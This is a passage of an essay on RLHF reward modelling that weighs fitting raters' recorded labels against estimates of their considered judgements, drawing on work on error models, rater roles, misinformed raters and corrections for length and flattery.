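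A considered judgement also requires only a careful reading, which is much less than Joe's new powers. But if a rater reads a pair carefully twice and chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, more care may not produce a single answer. Horter and colleagues, who used an AI judge to discount biased labels, assume that people have true preferences which biases can obscure. This assumption is safe for the Linda problem, but not for choosing between two messages of condolence.

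### Can developers estimate it?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, has argued that inferring what people want is very hard even with unlimited data. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, he says, working out what the person wants would still be an unsolved problem.

Even a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let an AI imitate that person, mistakes included, whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. To outperform the person, the AI needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair".

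A reward model learns to imitate how people rate answers, not how they write them. A policy trained with it can therefore learn to write better code than the raters could, because they only have to recognise good code. But if hurried raters favour a long answer that misses the user's mistake, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would favour it too.

Christiano doubts that anyone can write down a full model of human error. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, so describing every kind of error may be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. Developers can't train such a model in the usual way either, because accuracy at predicting decisions doesn't distinguish good error models from bad ones. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. By that reasoning,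 a simple error model is more likely to work for labels on who won Euro 2024 than for labels on advice about whether to leave a marriage.

However, a developer only needs an error model that is better than the default, not a complete one. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations that inferred rewards from the behaviour of people with known biases. The algorithm inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed that these people were rational apart from random slips than when it modelled their biases correctly. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that better models of people give more accurate rewards under certain conditions.

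But in the simulations with the correct model, the algorithm knew which bias each person had. Developers have to estimate it, and an overestimate can be worse than no correction. In the pair of responses about code, 56% of labels favour A. The table shows what happens for this pair if 30% of all answers default to the longer response, B, but the developer assumes a different share.

| Assumed share of answers that default to B | Estimated lead of A | Distance from the true lead of 1.39 |
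|---|---|---|
| 0% (labels at face value) | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.64 | 1.25 |

A guess that is ten points too low still halves the error, while one that is ten points too high leaves the developer slightly worse off than making no correction. A developer can't tell from the labels alone which row is right, so they need gold items or careful re-reading to set the correction, and should err on the low side.

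### Is the rater's judgement the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the target because they change over time and conflict across contexts. It argues that a general assistant should instead meet the ideal of a good assistant, and a specialised system should meet criteria suited to its task. For example, a chatbot that gives tax advice should get the law right whatever its raters think of the law. On this view, both labels and judgements are only evidence of whether a response meets the standard.

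This is a serious objection to the fourth premise. Developers still have to find out what a good assistant would do, however, and asking people is one of the few ways to do that. The rater's judgement can therefore be useful even if it isn't the final target.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns that an AI that learned only from observed preferences would copy people's lapses instead of serving their interests. It recommends building in principles that most people accept, such as that preferences shouldn't be circular. This is sensible but gives a developer little help. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the principle doesn't show which preference to distrust. A reward model that gives each response a single number also rules out circular preferences already.

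### The case for the recorded label

Recorded labels have a great practical advantage over unrecorded judgements because only the labels can be compared directly with a reward model's predictions. A developer can set some labels aside during training and count how often the model predicts them wrongly.

But anything that helps predict a click can improve the score on this test. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) tested ten language models on the HH-RLHF comparisons, then gave them extra information about each response, such as its length and whether it refused the request. Scores that had been below 0.74 rose to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length was one of several additions, and each had a weak effect by itself. But even if length had produced the whole improvement, the test couldn't have shown whether raters valued longer responses or merely defaulted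 to them.

In the code example, a model that allows for the 30% of answers that default to B predicts new labels exactly as well as one that treats every label as a real judgement, although the two models estimate very different leads for A over B. Held-out labels can reveal a poor response model, but they can't distinguish between two that make the same predictions.

Fitting the labels also seems to leave designers less room to substitute their own views. Designers who fit the latent judgements instead have to decide which patterns in the labels are errors, and they can treat an inconvenient opinion as a bias. For example, a company whose raters were strict about medical advice could call the strictness "excessive caution" and subtract it from the scores.

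The worry about designers' influence is reasonable, but they already have plenty through writing the guidelines, choosing the raters and setting the gold items. Fitting the labels also requires a response model, and the standard one builds in some assumptions that go unnoticed.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when labels depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who gave them, standard training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it wins across comparisons with all the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and every pair gets the same number of labels. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters put A first. B may be a good compromise,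 since nobody ranks it last, but a developer who uses the standard loss adopts that compromise, perhaps without meaning to.

Another argument for fitting the recorded labels is that people can inspect them for faults. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit that measures how strongly a set of labels favours or disfavours a trait, with zero meaning neither. Wordiness scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a chatbot arena, where people compare models' answers. Politeness scored 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01 respectively. Such an audit would be harder to interpret if someone had already adjusted the labels.

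A developer could avoid this problem by publishing both the original labels and the correction. An explicit correction may be easier to criticise than an unstated default. The larger obstacle is secrecy. According to Lambert, no open model had come with fully open human preference data as of 2026. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for a meaningful evaluation of how deployed systems handle different values.

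### Why the rater was asked

The right target also depends on what the designers wanted from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. In *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In *authority*, they have some right to settle the question, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the wider population.

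Suppose a user is locked out of their home and a chatbot explains how to pick the lock. A rater reads the reply carefully and marks it as harmful, but the developers think it is harmless.

| The rater's role | How the developers should treat the disagreement | What the reward model should fit |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Overrule the rater | The developers' judgement |
| Evidence about facts | Consider whether the rater knows something they don't, perhaps about burglary | Whether the reply is in fact harmful |
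| Evidence about community standards | Count the rater as one of those who find it harmful | The range of views in the community |
| Authority | Accept the raters' collective decision, even if they still disagree | That decision |

If the rater's role is to extend the designers' judgement, the label and the rater's considered judgement matter only as guides to what the designers think. A rater who disagrees with the designers is then a poor guide, however careful.

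The latent judgement matters most when the rater's label is used as evidence, because correcting for a rater's misreading of the reply improves that evidence. If the question is what the community thinks, though, the correction must not remove real disagreement. If 30% of people would consider the reply harmful after reading it properly, the correct answer is 30%, not the majority view that it is harmless.

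The best argument for fitting the recorded label is that raters have the authority to decide. Election officials may let a voter replace a spoiled ballot, but they don't count the vote that the person would have cast after more reading. In the same way, a developer who replaced raters' decisions with estimates of their considered judgements would be taking the decision back from them. However, few rating projects give raters this authority. Coyne argues that it requires raters who represent the population and developers who agree to be bound by their decisions.

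Coyne finds that raters play different roles in well-known projects. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence.

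Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that this leaves open whose standard they should apply. Some might guess at company policy, while others give their own opinion or their guess at the public's. Clearer wording can keep raters from answering different questions, a problem no error model can fix. Asking which response best fits company policy suggests the role of extension, asking whether most people would find a response offensive suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it suggests authority.

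Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for different qualities. Designers could decide on tone, raters could give evidence about medication doses and offensive language, and a representative group could decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on political controversies. A developer would then need to fit different targets for different parts of the reward, and somebody would still have to decide how much each part counts.

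### When a careful rater is misinformed

A careful, sincere rater can still be wrong about the facts. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study raters who are wrong about what an AI agent can do. In their main example, a self-driving car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, following the rater's preference may send it over the edge.

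Suppose a safe trip on the cliff road is worth 10, a fall is worth −100 and the long road is worth 5. The cliff road is better only if the car has more than about a 95% chance of staying on it. A rater who puts the chance at 99% chooses the cliff road and one who puts it at 90% chooses the long road, although the two have the same preferences about time and safety. Dandekar and colleagues account for this with a response model in which the rater's choice depends on how well the rater expects the agent to behave afterwards.

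They tested how much accurate beliefs matter with simulated raters and an agent that crossed a small grid with cliffs. When the agent never made random moves, raters who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.92, while raters who thought it moved at random half the time trained it to 3.47. When it did move at random half the time, raters who knew this trained it to −7.36, while raters who thought it never moved at random trained it to −8.45. With 10% random moves, however, overconfident raters did better than accurate ones, at 3.11 against 1.47.

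Dandekar and colleagues also recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from those who saw no introductory video.

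This is decent but not strong evidence that beliefs about an agent can affect labels. The analysis included only 46 people per group and only the answers in which they were extremely confident. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of the car. Participants' written comments did suggest that those who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities.

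A rater who overestimates the car has a considered judgement in favour of the cliff road, and won't change it by reading more carefully under the same instructions. A developer who corrects the label is therefore supplying knowledge that the rater didn't have, not just recovering the rater's judgement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws this distinction between what people's behaviour reveals they prefer and what they would want if they were rational and informed.

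The correction can still respect the rater's aims if the developer can separate them from the rater's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the rater believes the AI did and using that to infer the rater's goals. So far, it has shown that this can work only in theoretical toy examples. The separation is plausible for the cliff road, where the rater wants to arrive quickly and safely. It is harder for the reply about lock-picking, because the label "harmful" may reflect both a guess about burglaries and a view on how much risk is acceptable.

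Informing raters before they choose is simpler. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling them about the agent's known limitations or showing them its current behaviour. They warn that a developer could manipulate raters this way, for instance by hiding the agent's failures, so they recommend showing a representative sample of its behaviour. Informing raters is compatible with all of Coyne's roles, because the raters still make the judgement themselves.

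### Correcting only what everyone agrees is irrelevant

A compromise would be to correct only for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant, and not for anything that requires a view on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction between weak preferences and the effects of wording or order.

Screen position is an easy case because nobody thinks a response gets better by appearing on the left. If a rater always picks the left-hand response, averaging their choices over both orders shows no preference between the two. Unlike a cafeteria, which has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front, a reward model can favour neither option by giving both the same score.

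Even when people agree that a factor is irrelevant, they may not know how to correct for it. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later and picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon. The time of choosing shouldn't matter, but we can't infer from that whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right choice. If raters preferred blunt replies in the morning and gentle ones at night, a developer could average over the day, but the result would depend on how many people worked each shift.

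Length is a hard case because a longer response may contain a useful example or may just repeat itself. A developer could measure the effect of length alone by having raters compare responses with padded versions that add words but no information. Suppose the padded version wins 58% of the time. Padding alone then gives a lead of 0.32 in log-odds. If the longer of two ordinary responses wins 65% of the time, its lead is 0.62, and subtracting the effect of padding leaves 0.30, or a 57% preference. The developer can leave this remainder uncorrected because it may reflect a preference for the extra detail.

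Even correcting for wordiness requires some judgement about content, because someone has to decide what counts as padding. A summary at the end of a long answer repeats what came before, but some readers want one. The correction also won't transfer easily between projects. The labels in MultiPref favoured wordiness about twice as strongly as the arena votes did, and the difference could come from the raters, the task or the responses.

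Flattery is an even harder case. Suppose a user shares a short story, and response A praises it warmly while response B points out its weaknesses. After careful reading, 60% of raters prefer A. To call this preference a bias, the developer would have to believe that the story is poor or that honesty matters more than encouragement. Those are views about the content, so under the compromise the developer should leave the labels unchanged.

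The answer is different when flattery means agreeing with a false claim. A rater may know that muscle can't turn into fat but still favour the reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder. If the guidelines put correctness above tone, a more careful reading of them would change the label, so a correction would recover the rater's considered judgement. If the rater shares the user's mistake, only fact-checking will help.

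Developers may still penalise flattery even if careful raters like it. Coyne thinks tone is largely for designers to decide, and OpenAI's guidelines already discourage flattery. But developers should describe the penalty as their own policy, not as a correction of the raters' errors. Coyne warns that a company that claims to follow independent raters while keeping control itself can seem to shift responsibility for harm for which it is still mostly responsible.
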